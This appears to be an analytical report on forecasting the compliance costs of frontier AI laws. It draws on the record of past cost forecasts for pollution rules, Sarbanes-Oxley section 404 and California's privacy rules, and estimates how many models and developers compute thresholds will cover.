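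The Dutch plan makes up 87% of the forecast spending, so the fitted line mostly describes how well one consultant predicted one country's costs. The plan's largest item, waste management, was forecast to cost $4.8 billion and later cost $5.4 billion. Without it, the slope falls to about 0.71 (standard error 0.08), and the same test would reject the hypothesis of no bias. This doesn't prove that the forecasts were biased, because anyone can change a result by choosing which rule to drop after seeing the data. But the full-sample result depends on that one item, which makes it a poor guide to frontier AI laws.

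Simpson recognized that errors are probably larger on expensive rules, weighted the rules by their forecasts to account for this, and again could not reject the hypothesis of no bias. This weighting gives small rules more influence, which can also distort the result. The average ratio of outcome to forecast is about 1.1 for all 18 rules but about 0.9 without the food hygiene rule, which had a forecast of $5 million.

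### Which rules get checked

The 18 rules are a convenience sample, as Simpson says, made up of rules with good enough figures. Officials may have analyzed these rules more carefully than most, in which case the typical forecast is worse. Researchers may also be drawn to prominent rules, spectacular mistakes or policies that economists like, such as tradable permits. Of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, 11 are about the sulphur dioxide permits, partly because power plants have to publish so much data.

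Nobody can check the forecast for a rule that never took effect. Suppose two bills would each cost $100 million, and analysts estimate one at $60 million and the other at $140 million. If legislators pass only the one that looks cheap, the record will contain an underestimate and no overestimate. Because this selection hides overestimates, forecasts for all proposed rules could be higher, relative to true costs, than forecasts for the rules that passed. If researchers prefer to study embarrassing overestimates, however, the record will contain too many of them. Nobody has measured either effect, so a forecaster can't correct for them.

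Resources for the Future later tried to avoid the problem by studying whole classes of rules, such as every limit on toxic air pollutants under one section of the Clean Air Act. Morgenstern says gaps in the data made this impossible. The institute instead chose eight studies through two competitions for research proposals, judged partly on originality, and added a ninth that it came across later. The nine studies suggested that advance estimates have a slight tendency to overstate both costs and benefits. That agrees with the older counts, but judging proposals on originality may have favored unusual rules.

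Fraas and colleagues don't settle the question either, but their review is more useful on causes. They sort economists' explanations for wrong forecasts into six groups and give the likely direction of the error for each. Unforeseen innovation mainly leads to overestimates, and costs that analysts leave out mainly lead to underestimates. The other four can lead to either: the regulator's approach to estimating, a long rulemaking process, a mistaken baseline and wrong assumptions about compliance. For 10 of the 13 EPA rules they examined, companies complied differently from how the agency expected. The economists could tell whether that change alone had raised or lowered costs for only three of the 10. It lowered them for two rules and raised them for one.

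Germany may have the best data for a proper test. A government report published by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, describes how the national statistics office measures the number of cases, the time people spend and the cost of materials under new rules, usually at least two years after they take effect. The office checked 44 sets of rules in 2022 and 50 in 2023, which together contained more than 2,200 separate requirements. These aren't a random sample, because the office concentrates on rules with especially large costs or savings, or with particular political or social importance. The report's chapter on these checks doesn't give the number of forecasts that were too high. Such a count would be a much better basis for a correction than 18 rules from four countries.

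### When to correct an estimate

Simpson suggests that the problem with cost estimates may be unreliability more than bias. If estimates are always 20% too high, a reader can correct the next one with simple arithmetic. But if they are sometimes three times the actual cost and sometimes a third of it, no percentage correction will help, and the reader needs a wider range.

A forecaster should move the central estimate only after finding a specific fault in it, with evidence of the fault's direction and rough size. The EPA's cost estimate for its 2004 rule on emissions from car factories' paint shops had such a fault. Manufacturers and paint suppliers were already working on low-emission coatings, and the agency acknowledged that new coatings would be cheaper than equipment to clean the exhaust air, but it assumed that most plants would install the equipment. Fraas and colleagues conclude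 that the EPA probably overestimated the cost, and a careful reader could have suspected this at the time.

The size of any correction to a new estimate should depend on the specific error in that estimate. Another EPA rule let pulp mills meet a single limit for the whole mill, but the agency estimated costs as if every unit in the mill had to meet its own limit. About 25% of the mills used the whole-mill option, and their capital costs were about 25% lower than forecast. If those mills were typical in size, correcting the mistake would have cut the forecast of total capital costs by only about 6%. For the renewable fuel rule, which relied on an overoptimistic forecast of fuel from grasses and farm waste, a correction would have raised the estimate.

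The same approach works for AI laws with overlapping duties, such as those of California and Illinois, where the forecaster should remove the duplicated work and recalculate the total. Correcting the faulty input is better than discounting the total, because a forecaster who fixes the baseline and the compliance rate and then also subtracts a percentage for "usual overestimation" corrects the same errors twice.

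A forecaster's own track record can also justify adjusting the estimate, if it covers several similar rules and the errors are mostly in the same direction. OSHA's forecasts in Simpson's sample come closest to meeting those conditions. Four of the five were too high, and together they were about four times the later cost, although poor compliance explains part of the gap. No forecaster has a comparable record on frontier AI rules.

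Company figures are a partial exception. Simpson cites a Stockholm Environment Institute study which found that the costs industry presented in negotiations were consistently higher than the later costs. But even this isn't enough to work out what percentage to take off a new estimate.

In every other case, the forecaster should leave the central estimate alone and widen the range around it. That includes the common case where the forecaster suspects companies will find cheaper methods but can't name one. Stating whether the central estimate is an average or a median also helps, because someone setting a budget needs the average, even though the actual cost will usually be lower.

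These figures don't support a flat discount. It would have been far too small for the OSHA rules and would have made the British forecasts worse, because they were already too low overall. Cutting all 18 forecasts in Simpson's table by 10% would have moved nine closer to the later cost and nine further away. A 25% cut would have improved eight and worsened ten, and the errors would have added up to $5.6 billion instead of $5.4 billion.

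## Rules made of reports, audits and records

Frontier AI laws consist mostly of paperwork, testing and audits, so pollution rules may be a poor guide to their cost. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the best-documented paperwork rule, cost companies several times what the regulator had forecast. The likely error in a forecast may therefore depend on which past rules it is compared with. Someone who judges an AI audit by the record of pollution rules might expect the cost forecast to be too high and find that it was too low.

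### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to report each year on its internal controls over financial reporting, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to attest to the managers' assessment.

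The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, forecast in June 2003 that its rule would cost $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in a short review, *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2003), that the total included about 3.8 million hours of staff time and $481 million for outside professionals. Subtracting the $481 million leaves about $759 million for staff, or $200 an hour. That was a generous wage, so the forecast must have gone wrong elsewhere, mainly in the hours. The magazine CFO reported that the SEC first assumed five hours per filing and then 383 hours per company, and that the $91,000 left out the extra fees auditors would charge.

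Companies expected much more work than the regulator did, but they still seem to have guessed too low. Financial Executives International surveyed 83 companies in May 2003 and found that they expected to spend about 6,000 hours each. By the next survey, the average was about 15,000 hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2004), and Accounting Today put the cost at just under $2 million. After the first year of compliance, the association surveyed 217 companies and found an average cost of $4.36 million. CIO Insight's *Public Companies Find SarbOx Compliance Expensive* compares this with an earlier figure of $3.14 million. The surveys covered different companies, so some of the rise may reflect who answered. Industry's forecasts for pollution rules were also usually higher than the regulator's, but they were usually too high.

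According to CFO, the large accounting firms told the SEC in December 2005 that they expected average costs at their bigger clients to drop from $7.3 million in the first year to $4.3 million in the second. For 120 smaller clients, they expected a drop from $1.5 million to $900,000. The firms attributed much of the first-year cost to one-time work, according to Compliance Week, but they earned fees from these audits and had a reason to reassure the regulator. *Audit costs, material weaknesses under SOX Section 404* found no substantial drop in audit fees after the first year. Both the firms' expectation and the paper's finding could be correct, because audit fees made up only a quarter to a third of total costs in the firms' data.

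In 2007 the SEC told managers to focus on the controls that mattered most and approved a new auditing standard that let auditors do less testing at simpler companies. The SEC (2009) surveyed finance executives about their costs before and after these reforms, and about 35% responded.

| Companies | Measure | Before the 2007 reforms | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an auditor's attestation | Average | $2.87 million | $2.33 million |
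| With an auditor's attestation | Median | $1.19 million | $1.04 million |
| Managers' report only | Average | $425,000 | $336,000 |
| Managers' report only | Median | $111,000 | $162,000 |

Companies with an auditor's attestation expected their average cost to fall again, to $2.03 million, in the year then under way. The reforms probably caused part of the decline. Companies in their second year of full compliance paid significantly less after the reforms than second-year companies had paid before them, so experience alone doesn't explain the difference. For companies complying for the first time, the fall in average cost was not statistically significant. The results for companies with only a managers' report are also hard to interpret, because their average cost fell while their median cost rose.

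The SEC's original forecast was too low in all of the following comparisons, but the size of the error depends on which costs and companies are compared. One survey's figure of $4.36 million is 48 times the SEC's forecast of $91,000, but it includes auditors' fees and covers companies in their most expensive year. Companies with only a managers' report are a closer match for what the SEC was forecasting. After the reforms, their average cost was 3.7 times the forecast and their median cost was 1.8 times, though these were mostly small companies and the SEC's figure was an average for companies of all sizes. Before the reforms, the average cost at companies with an auditor was about $2.05 million even without the auditor's fee for this work, more than 22 times the forecast.

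### Why paperwork costs more than it looks

Forecasters usually start estimating the cost of a report from the time needed to write it, but section 404 also made companies repair the things they had to report on. American law already required public companies to keep effective controls, and the SEC read it that way in 2003, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Although the new rule formally added only an assessment and a report, some companies had probably neglected their controls and had to fix them before a manager and an auditor signed a public statement. SEC economists compare this to "deferred maintenance" and point out that which law the cost is attributed to depends on the baseline. It belongs to the older law if the baseline is what companies should have done anyway, and to section 404 if the baseline is what they would have done without it.

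Auditors can add to the cost of a new standard. They have a reason to be cautious, because they may face blame for a fault they overlook, while the client pays for any extra tests. One aim of the 2007 auditing standard was to eliminate unnecessary procedures and let auditors rely more on work others had already done. The average audit fee that companies attributed to section 404 then fell by 21%, from $821,000 to $652,000.

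Vague wording has a similar effect. In 2025 California's legislators considered AB 1018, a bill to regulate automated decision systems. The State Water Board warned that the bill's definition of these systems was loose enough to include Excel workbooks. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) cites this warning as evidence of the bill's reach. A company unsure whether such a law covers a tool can ask a lawyer or treat the tool as covered, and both cost money. A forecaster who counts only the obvious cases will miss this spending.

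Many companies also buy help. Those with an auditor's attestation paid other outside firms an average of $438,000 for section 404 work before the reforms and $311,000 afterwards, a fall of 29%. Such costs can fall as companies build templates, install software and train staff, and as advisers learn which questions a regulator asks. Frontier AI developers may benefit less, because they are too few to create a large market for specialized software and each new model may need new tests. Safety frameworks and reporting templates are easier to reuse than tests.

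### Burden hours with little checking behind them

US agencies must estimate the burden hours, or staff time, that each form, report or record they require will take. In 2018 the GAO reviewed 200 of these estimates. Rinehart reports that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. The overestimate may well have been the bigger mistake, since 12 million hours would be worth about $677 million at $56.40 an hour, the wage used in California's privacy assessment.

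The GAO found that many agencies had no standard method and relied on the judgement of individual analysts, and that internal reviews had missed significant errors. For 76 of the 200 estimates, the agency had not converted the hours into dollars. The two extreme cases show that an official estimate of hours may have had very little checking and can be far too high or far too low, but they don't show which way a typical estimate errs. Timing ten volunteers on the task could improve some of these estimates.

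### California's privacy rules

The California privacy assessment shows how much a paperwork forecast can depend on assumptions about existing practice. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) allowed each business 120 hours, or $6,768, for risk assessments, although they explain that a complete assessment typically takes months and involves several employees. They counted only the organizing and record-keeping that the new rules added, assuming that every business already obeyed existing law and had the underlying information. They also priced roughly one assessment per business, although some businesses will need several.

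At least one assumption pushed the estimate up. The economists gave every business the same cost, even though complying in California should cost less for businesses already subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or Colorado's privacy law, which have largely similar requirements. They did not try to estimate the saving.

For automated decisions, the economists assumed that each business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, or $21,874 to $32,810 at $91.14 an hour. They based the hours on their own understanding of the rules and on what industry experts had told them about other parts of the package. Averaging the same three coverage scenarios as for risk assessments (25%, 50% and 100%) gave an estimate of $835 million.

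Cybersecurity audits were the largest expected cost. The economists expected 25,167 businesses to need one, each costing $56,250 for a business with less than $100 million in revenue, $150,000 for one with up to $1 billion and $362,500 for the largest. They lowered these figures by 30% for businesses that already assessed their security against a recognized framework. They put the first-year cost of the whole package at about $3.46 billion, including $369 million for updates to older rules. Consultants for the state's business lobby, CalChamber (2024), called the estimate too low and noted that it left out the effects of consumers and businesses changing their behaviour.

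In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the rules, which reduced the expected first-year cost to about $1.2 billion (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The rules on automated decisions now apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. Businesses no longer need a risk assessment for behavioural advertising. Audits became simpler, and smaller businesses got more time to complete their first one.

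The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains the new figures in enough detail to rebuild them. The last column below applies the agency's stated changes to the original estimates and counts only the businesses in the first wave of audits.

| Part of the rules | First year, original | Main changes | First year, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
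| Cybersecurity audits | $2,051 million | 25% fewer hours; all businesses assumed to use a framework already; smaller businesses start later | $595 million |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | 5,233 businesses covered, 10% of those under the privacy law | $143 million |
| Updates to older rules | $369 million | Several duties removed | $317 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | 2% fewer businesses, 10% fewer hours | $183 million |
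| Total | $3,462 million | | $1,238 million |

The result agrees with the published $1.2 billion. It also shows that nearly half of the $2.2 billion reduction did not come from lighter duties. About $544 million is the cost of smaller businesses' audits, which were postponed to later years. Another $533 million was removed because the agency changed an assumption about the baseline. The exact split depends on the order in which the changes are applied. The agency's ten-year estimate, which includes the postponed audits, fell by half, from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, while its first-year estimate fell by 64%.

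The changed assumption is questionable because it rests on what businesses ought to be doing. The economists had asked people in the industry how many businesses already assessed their security against a recognized framework, and estimated 10% of the smallest group, 20% of the middle group and 50% of the largest. The agency replaced these figures with 100%, reasoning that the law already requires reasonable security, so all businesses should be using a framework. If the economists' percentages were roughly right, many businesses will have to do the missing work before or during their first audit, much as companies did under section 404.

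The estimated cost of the rules on automated decisions fell almost entirely because the agency now expects them to cover fewer businesses. Its estimate dropped 83%, from an average equivalent to about 30,500 businesses to 5,233, which matches the 83% saving reported in Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The narrower definition must reduce coverage, but the agency based the new 10% share of businesses covered on its own "knowledge and expertise", and that share is well below the lowest of the three original scenarios. If the true share were 25%, the cost would be about $358 million instead of $143 million.

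The benefit forecasts are even harder to believe. The agency expects the narrower rules to bring businesses $282 billion in benefits over ten years, up from $186 billion for the stricter version. It expects $111 billion of the $282 billion to come in the tenth year, which is 50 times the nearly $2.2 billion in internet crime losses that Californians reported to the FBI in 2023. Many crimes go unreported and losses are growing, but unreported crime and growth would both have to be very large to account for the difference.

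Nobody can check the costs yet. Businesses must send the agency their first information about risk assessments by 1 April 2028, according to LexBlog, and the largest businesses' first audits are due the same day.

### Asking language models for the hours

Rinehart tested whether AI chatbots could be a better source of hours than an analyst's judgement. For automated decisions, Claude and Grok estimated between 450 and 730 hours in the first year, against the official 240 to 360. ChatGPT's range was 80 to 300. Rinehart concludes that the official figures may suffer from "systematic underestimation", but ChatGPT's range was mostly below the official one, and its estimate for the federal AI reporting rule was also below the government's. The models' estimates were more consistent for later years, when all three were much higher than California's.

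Rinehart has since applied the method to other bills. For the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, estimates from several models ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a frontier developer's first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. For AB 1018, four models produced ten-year costs from $620,000 to $8.3 million per company. Part of that 13-fold spread is genuine, because the low figure is for a company using a decision system and the high one is for a company developing it. But the hourly wages assumed also differed widely, from $65 to $70 in Grok's estimate to $150 to $250 in Gemini's. The mix of staff Grok listed works out at about $80. Rinehart acknowledges that the economy-wide totals are rough and probably too high.

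Even close agreement among the three models would be weak evidence of what companies will spend, because the models' estimates are less independent than timesheets from three companies would be. The models were trained on much of the same text, which probably includes law firms' warnings, software vendors' marketing and trade groups' comments. If those sources exaggerate the costs, all three estimates could be too high. Rinehart also gave the models the same role, and a model prompted to act as a compliance officer may list every task that a cautious officer could think of.

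Models can still help a forecaster list tasks that an official estimate has left out. To test the models' estimates of hours, a researcher would need to compare them with the hours companies later record, ideally for rules whose results were not in the training data. Asking a current model to forecast the cost of section 404 would be a poor test, because its training data probably includes the actual cost.

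The models may well be right that costs fall after the first year. Section 404 gives a better reason to expect this, but it suggests a smaller fall. California's economists assumed that each later year would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first, while the accounting firms expected second-year costs under section 404 to be about 60% of first-year costs. At that rate, the second year of California's original audit requirement would have cost about $1.2 billion, twice the economists' highest figure for a later year.

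### Choosing a reference class for an AI rule

Section 404 is famous partly because it cost so much more than forecast, so it can't be treated as typical of paperwork rules. Many other reporting requirements may have cost what officials expected, or less, without anyone writing about them. The GAO's examples include a huge overestimate. Multiplying every paperwork estimate by four would be the same mistake as cutting every pollution estimate by a quarter.

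It is more useful to ask which features made section 404 expensive and whether the new duty shares them. GAO's *Internal Control* did this for audits of internal controls at federal agencies. It argues that some causes of the overrun at public companies should matter much less there, because auditors of federal agencies had tested such controls for years. Public companies had no similar requirement before section 404, so they had more new work to do.

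By that reasoning, Illinois's yearly audit of large developers is the AI duty most like section 404. An outside auditor has to check the company's conduct against a document, with far less settled practice to draw on than financial auditors had in 2004. The developer may also need to collect evidence it never kept before, or change how it works so the auditor doesn't find a gap. Forecasts would be much less risky for an audit limited to a few checkable promises. Legislators and regulators can influence the audit's scope after the law passes by telling auditors how much testing is enough, as the SEC did in 2007.

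A single AI law can contain duties from several classes, and a forecaster should split them up before looking for precedents.

| Duty | Closest precedent | Most likely omission or error |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Section 404(b) | Auditors' extra tests, and repairs before the first audit |
| Published safety framework that the company must follow | Section 404(a); California's risk assessments | Work needed to make practice match the document |
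| Registration and other fixed-content filings | Burden-hour estimates | Hours per filing, in either direction |
| Stronger security or other technical safeguards | Pollution and workplace rules | Cheaper methods, or companies that don't comply |

The cost of the duty in the second row is easy to underestimate because the largest developers already publish frameworks. A legally binding framework can cost more than a voluntary one with the same wording. Once a false or broken promise can bring a penalty, lawyers will want to review the text, and someone has to keep proof that staff followed it. A developer that already keeps such proof will pay little more. If a developer doesn't, the forecaster can't infer much about the cost of compliance from its published framework and needs to ask the staff who would have to produce the evidence.

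Given these precedents, a forecaster should estimate the first year separately, because start-up work would distort an average applied to every year. For an audit with no settled standard, the upper end of the range should be several times the central estimate, as section 404 shows. A range that wide would be hard to justify for a short form covering facts a company already holds.

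## Counting the developers and models a compute threshold will cover

Officials often misjudged how many plants, workers or vehicles older rules would cover. They could easily make the same mistake with a compute threshold, because the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold equal to the world's largest training run would be a tenth of the largest run 17 months later.

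In the spring of 2025, two groups published detailed forecasts of the number of models above various thresholds. Many of the duties in the state laws fall on developers, so a forecaster has to convert these model counts into developer counts.

### How Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold through 2028. They used Epoch's database of notable models, meaning those that are widely cited or used, expensive to train, state of the art or historically important. They fitted their forecast to data from 2017 to 2023 because the 2024 entries were probably incomplete. The method has four steps.

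1. **Project total compute.** The training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year. An analysis by Dean expected the compute available for all AI work to grow 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They call this weighting subjective.
2. **Split it between training and other uses.** They assumed that 40% would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, to running models for users and to other work.
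3. **Divide the training compute by model size.** In past years, models ten times as large had received about ten times as much compute in total. About 90% of a year's training compute therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% to the tenfold band below.
4. **Assume a share for the largest run.** GPT-3 used 46% of the training compute recorded for 2020, while the largest model of 2022 used 15%. For future years they drew the share mostly from between 5% and 50%, with a middle value of about 16%.

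Kumar and Manning then filled each size band with randomly drawn models until the band's compute ran out. They repeated this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. They expected 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (90% range: 45 to 148).

| End of year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest |
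|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

These figures tend to be too low because the database includes only notable models. The undercount is probably small near the frontier, where almost every model is notable, but it will grow as 10²⁵ FLOP becomes an ordinary amount of training compute.

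### Fixed and relative thresholds

The last column of the table is for a threshold that moves with the largest training run. It covers a steady median of 14 to 16 new models a year, while the totals above the two fixed thresholds grow faster every year. A simplified version of the calculation shows why. If ten times as much compute goes to models ten times as large, every tenfold band of sizes contains about the same number of models:

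**new models per tenfold band ≈ 2.3 ÷ largest run's share of the year's training compute**

With a share of 16%, each band has 14 or 15 new models a year. A relative threshold always covers one band, while a fixed threshold covers more bands as the largest run grows. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year, the fixed threshold covers about six-tenths of a band more, or nine more new models than the year before.

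The forecast count is steady partly because Kumar and Manning used the same distribution for the largest run's share in every future year. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A regulator with a relative threshold could still have twice as much work in one year as in another.

The largest run's share is also the input that matters most in the simplified calculation, which gives 73 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, close to the published median of 81. Holding that share at 50% throughout reduces the count to about 32, and holding it at 5% raises it to about 143. These two results span nearly the whole published range, so most of the uncertainty is about whether a few companies will dominate the largest training runs or many will take part.

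The total also depends on how fast training compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute grew at that pace instead of 4.1-fold, the simplified total for 2028 would fall from 73 to 41. But the leading developers' spending on compute is growing faster than chip sales, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also estimates that the top five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves them room to take a larger share.

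A relative threshold also has drawbacks. Kumar and Manning point out that the better choice depends on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. A model that could help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a rival trains a larger one. A developer would also need to know before a long training run whether the finished model will be covered. Kumar and Manning's version would reduce that uncertainty by fixing the reference model for three months at a time.

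The EU and the three American states all chose fixed thresholds, but the AI Act lets the European Commission update the EU's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act sets no formula for doing so, and describes a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, that increase would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. Forecasters looking several years ahead should give a separate probability that the threshold will change, because no plausible adjustment to the growth rate would have as large an effect so soon.

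### How well the method fits earlier years

Kumar and Manning applied their method retrospectively to 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with the database. In all 24 comparisons, half for fixed thresholds and half for relative ones, the actual count was inside the 90% range. For example, the database had 19 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2023, and the method gave 22, with a range of 13 to 44.

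They call this considerable evidence that their future ranges will hold, but the test is easier than it looks. They had fitted the method to data from the same years they tested it on. In four of the comparisons, no model had reached the threshold, and the method gave a range of zero to zero. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, 2023 was the only year tested in which any model had reached it. For that year, the method gave a median of four, which was the actual number, and a range of zero to five.

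The method also gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2024, compared with 24 in Epoch's data. This is a better check because Kumar and Manning left 2024 out when fitting the trends. However, they set the size of that year's largest model to its estimated actual size, which a forecaster working in 2023 wouldn't have known.

### Epoch's projection and the count so far

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method. It first projected the largest training run from investment in hardware, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then projected the number of notable models per year and assumed their sizes would follow the historical distribution. Its median projection was about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026, 30 at the start of 2027, 80 at the start of 2028 and 235 at the start of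 2030.

Epoch also modelled two extremes. In the conservative scenario, investment stalls and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest, which gives 10 models at the start of 2027 and 61 in 2030. In the aggressive scenario, the largest computing cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030, and the totals are 80 at the start of 2027 and 528 in 2030.

Epoch tested a simpler version of its method on years it had held back. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 at four thresholds and was wrong by five models on average. Using data up to 2019, its average error was 8.5 models. This is a fairer test than Kumar and Manning's, but an average error of five would be serious for a regulator expecting ten models.

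Epoch's forecast of 30 for the end of 2026 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24. This agreement is weak confirmation because both forecasts rely on the same database. For the end of 2027, the forecasts are further apart, at 80 and 47.

The public count has so far been at or below both medians. Epoch AI's itemised list, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 models estimated to be above 10²⁵ FLOP. Only two of them are above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶). Epoch's later summary adds Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

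Epoch's data for 2025 may include a few more models above 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) summarizes the 37 notable models from that year that have compute estimates. They average 4.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Grok-3 and Grok 4 account for nearly two-thirds of this, and the remainder is enough for at most five more models above 10²⁶. The count at the end of 2025 was therefore between three and seven, compared with a median of seven from Kumar and Manning and about 10 from Epoch.

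That doesn't show that the forecasts were too high, because models without a compute estimate aren't counted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size, amount of training data or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Epoch's summary, written after July 2026, still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run.

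Part of the explanation may be that single training runs have grown more slowly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods. Kumar and Manning count experiments among the other uses of compute, so a lasting shift toward experiments would make their totals too high. Public data can't yet distinguish slower growth from greater secrecy, and the forecasts for the end of 2026 remain untested.

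### Why the number of companies is smaller

The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made more than half of them, with eight, six and five models respectively. Epoch counts a model and its later variants as one if they share an original training run. A law that counted each variant as a new model would cover more models but the same 12 developers.

The revenue test in the American state laws exempts more companies from the heavier duties. A start-up that raises enough money for one very large training run could exceed the compute threshold years before it reaches $500 million in revenue. A small laboratory inside a large group could meet the revenue test with little revenue of its own, because California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue along with the developer's.

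A forecaster also has to check where each company offers its models, not just where it trains them. The EU's rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission. Kumar and Manning warn that their totals include models that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate, because they are available only in countries such as China. Epoch's list has three Chinese developers, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, and one from Saudi Arabia.

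Companies that modify someone else's model could push the number up. Under EU guidelines, a modified model counts as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Few companies will come near that for the largest models. *Thomson* (2026) describes models built by further training of existing ones, the largest of which took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of the compute at the EU threshold is about seven times that. California may be different. According to a legal commentary on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), its law adds retraining to a model's total compute, so a model that starts below the threshold could cross it later.

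Other developers may build highly capable models and stay below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using much more compute when the model answers questions. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can have a similar effect if the law doesn't count the larger model's compute. The European Commission can designate such models individually. Forecasting how many it will designate requires predicting officials' decisions, and compute trends are of little help with that.

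Where developers don't disclose compute, the public list can wrongly include or omit models. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It often has to infer a model's compute from its test scores, and when it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also names 22 models that are probably below 10²⁵ FLOP but that it can't confidently rule out. These errors affect the count of models more than the count of developers, because OpenAI, for example, is one developer whether it has seven or eight models above the threshold.

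Both forecasts omit models that companies use internally and never release. Most of these models probably belong to developers that have also released a large model, so counting them would add few companies to the total.

### How many developers the laws cover now

The US Commerce Department forecast in the Federal Register (2024) that the rule would cover zero to 15 companies. The count included any companies that owned large computing clusters but trained no models. The low end was zero because the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP exceeded the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use". Officials expected the number of companies to rise but thought raising the threshold might limit the increase. The government later revoked the executive order behind the rule.

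The European Commission has said that "a handful of companies" develop models with systemic risk. Epoch's list suggests more, with 12 developers that had models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, although some may not have offered those models in Europe. On 24 August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one, according to 虎嗅网, but the Commission has not published the full list. Only providers of models with systemic risk got the additional questions about the heavier duties, so the number of companies with those duties is probably well below 30, and 10 to 25 is a reasonable range.

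California's law doesn't make developers register, so there is no official list to count. New York's registration will soon produce one for large developers. Until then, the most useful proxy is a list of companies with enough hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five have very probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and met the revenue test, although public estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP exist for only two.

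| Rule | Official figure | Estimate from public data, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | 0 to 15 companies, including owners of large clusters | None; the order behind it was revoked |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | "A handful of companies" | 10 to 25 providers |
| California SB 53, large developers | No register | About 7, range 5 to 12 |
| New York RAISE Act, large developers | Registration due 1 January 2027 | About 7, range 5 to 12 |

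### From a model count to a developer count

The estimate of seven large developers in New York starts from Kumar and Manning's median of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026.

1. Epoch's list had 33 models from 12 developers, or 2.75 each. Dividing 24 by 2.75 gives about nine developers.
2. Suppose that one of the nine doesn't develop, deploy or operate its models in New York. That leaves eight.
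3. Suppose that one of the eight earned less than $500 million in the previous year. That leaves seven large developers, plus one smaller developer with lighter duties.

Repeating the division with Kumar and Manning's range of 12 to 38 models gives about four to 14 developers before any exclusions. The low end should be five, because at least five companies very probably qualify already. Subtracting two developers from the high end for the location and revenue exclusions leaves 12. The range of five to 12 is a judgement, not a statistical 90% range, because the error in the ratio of models to developers and in the two exclusions has not been measured. The same estimate applies to California and, from January, to Illinois, unless a developer operates in one state and not another.

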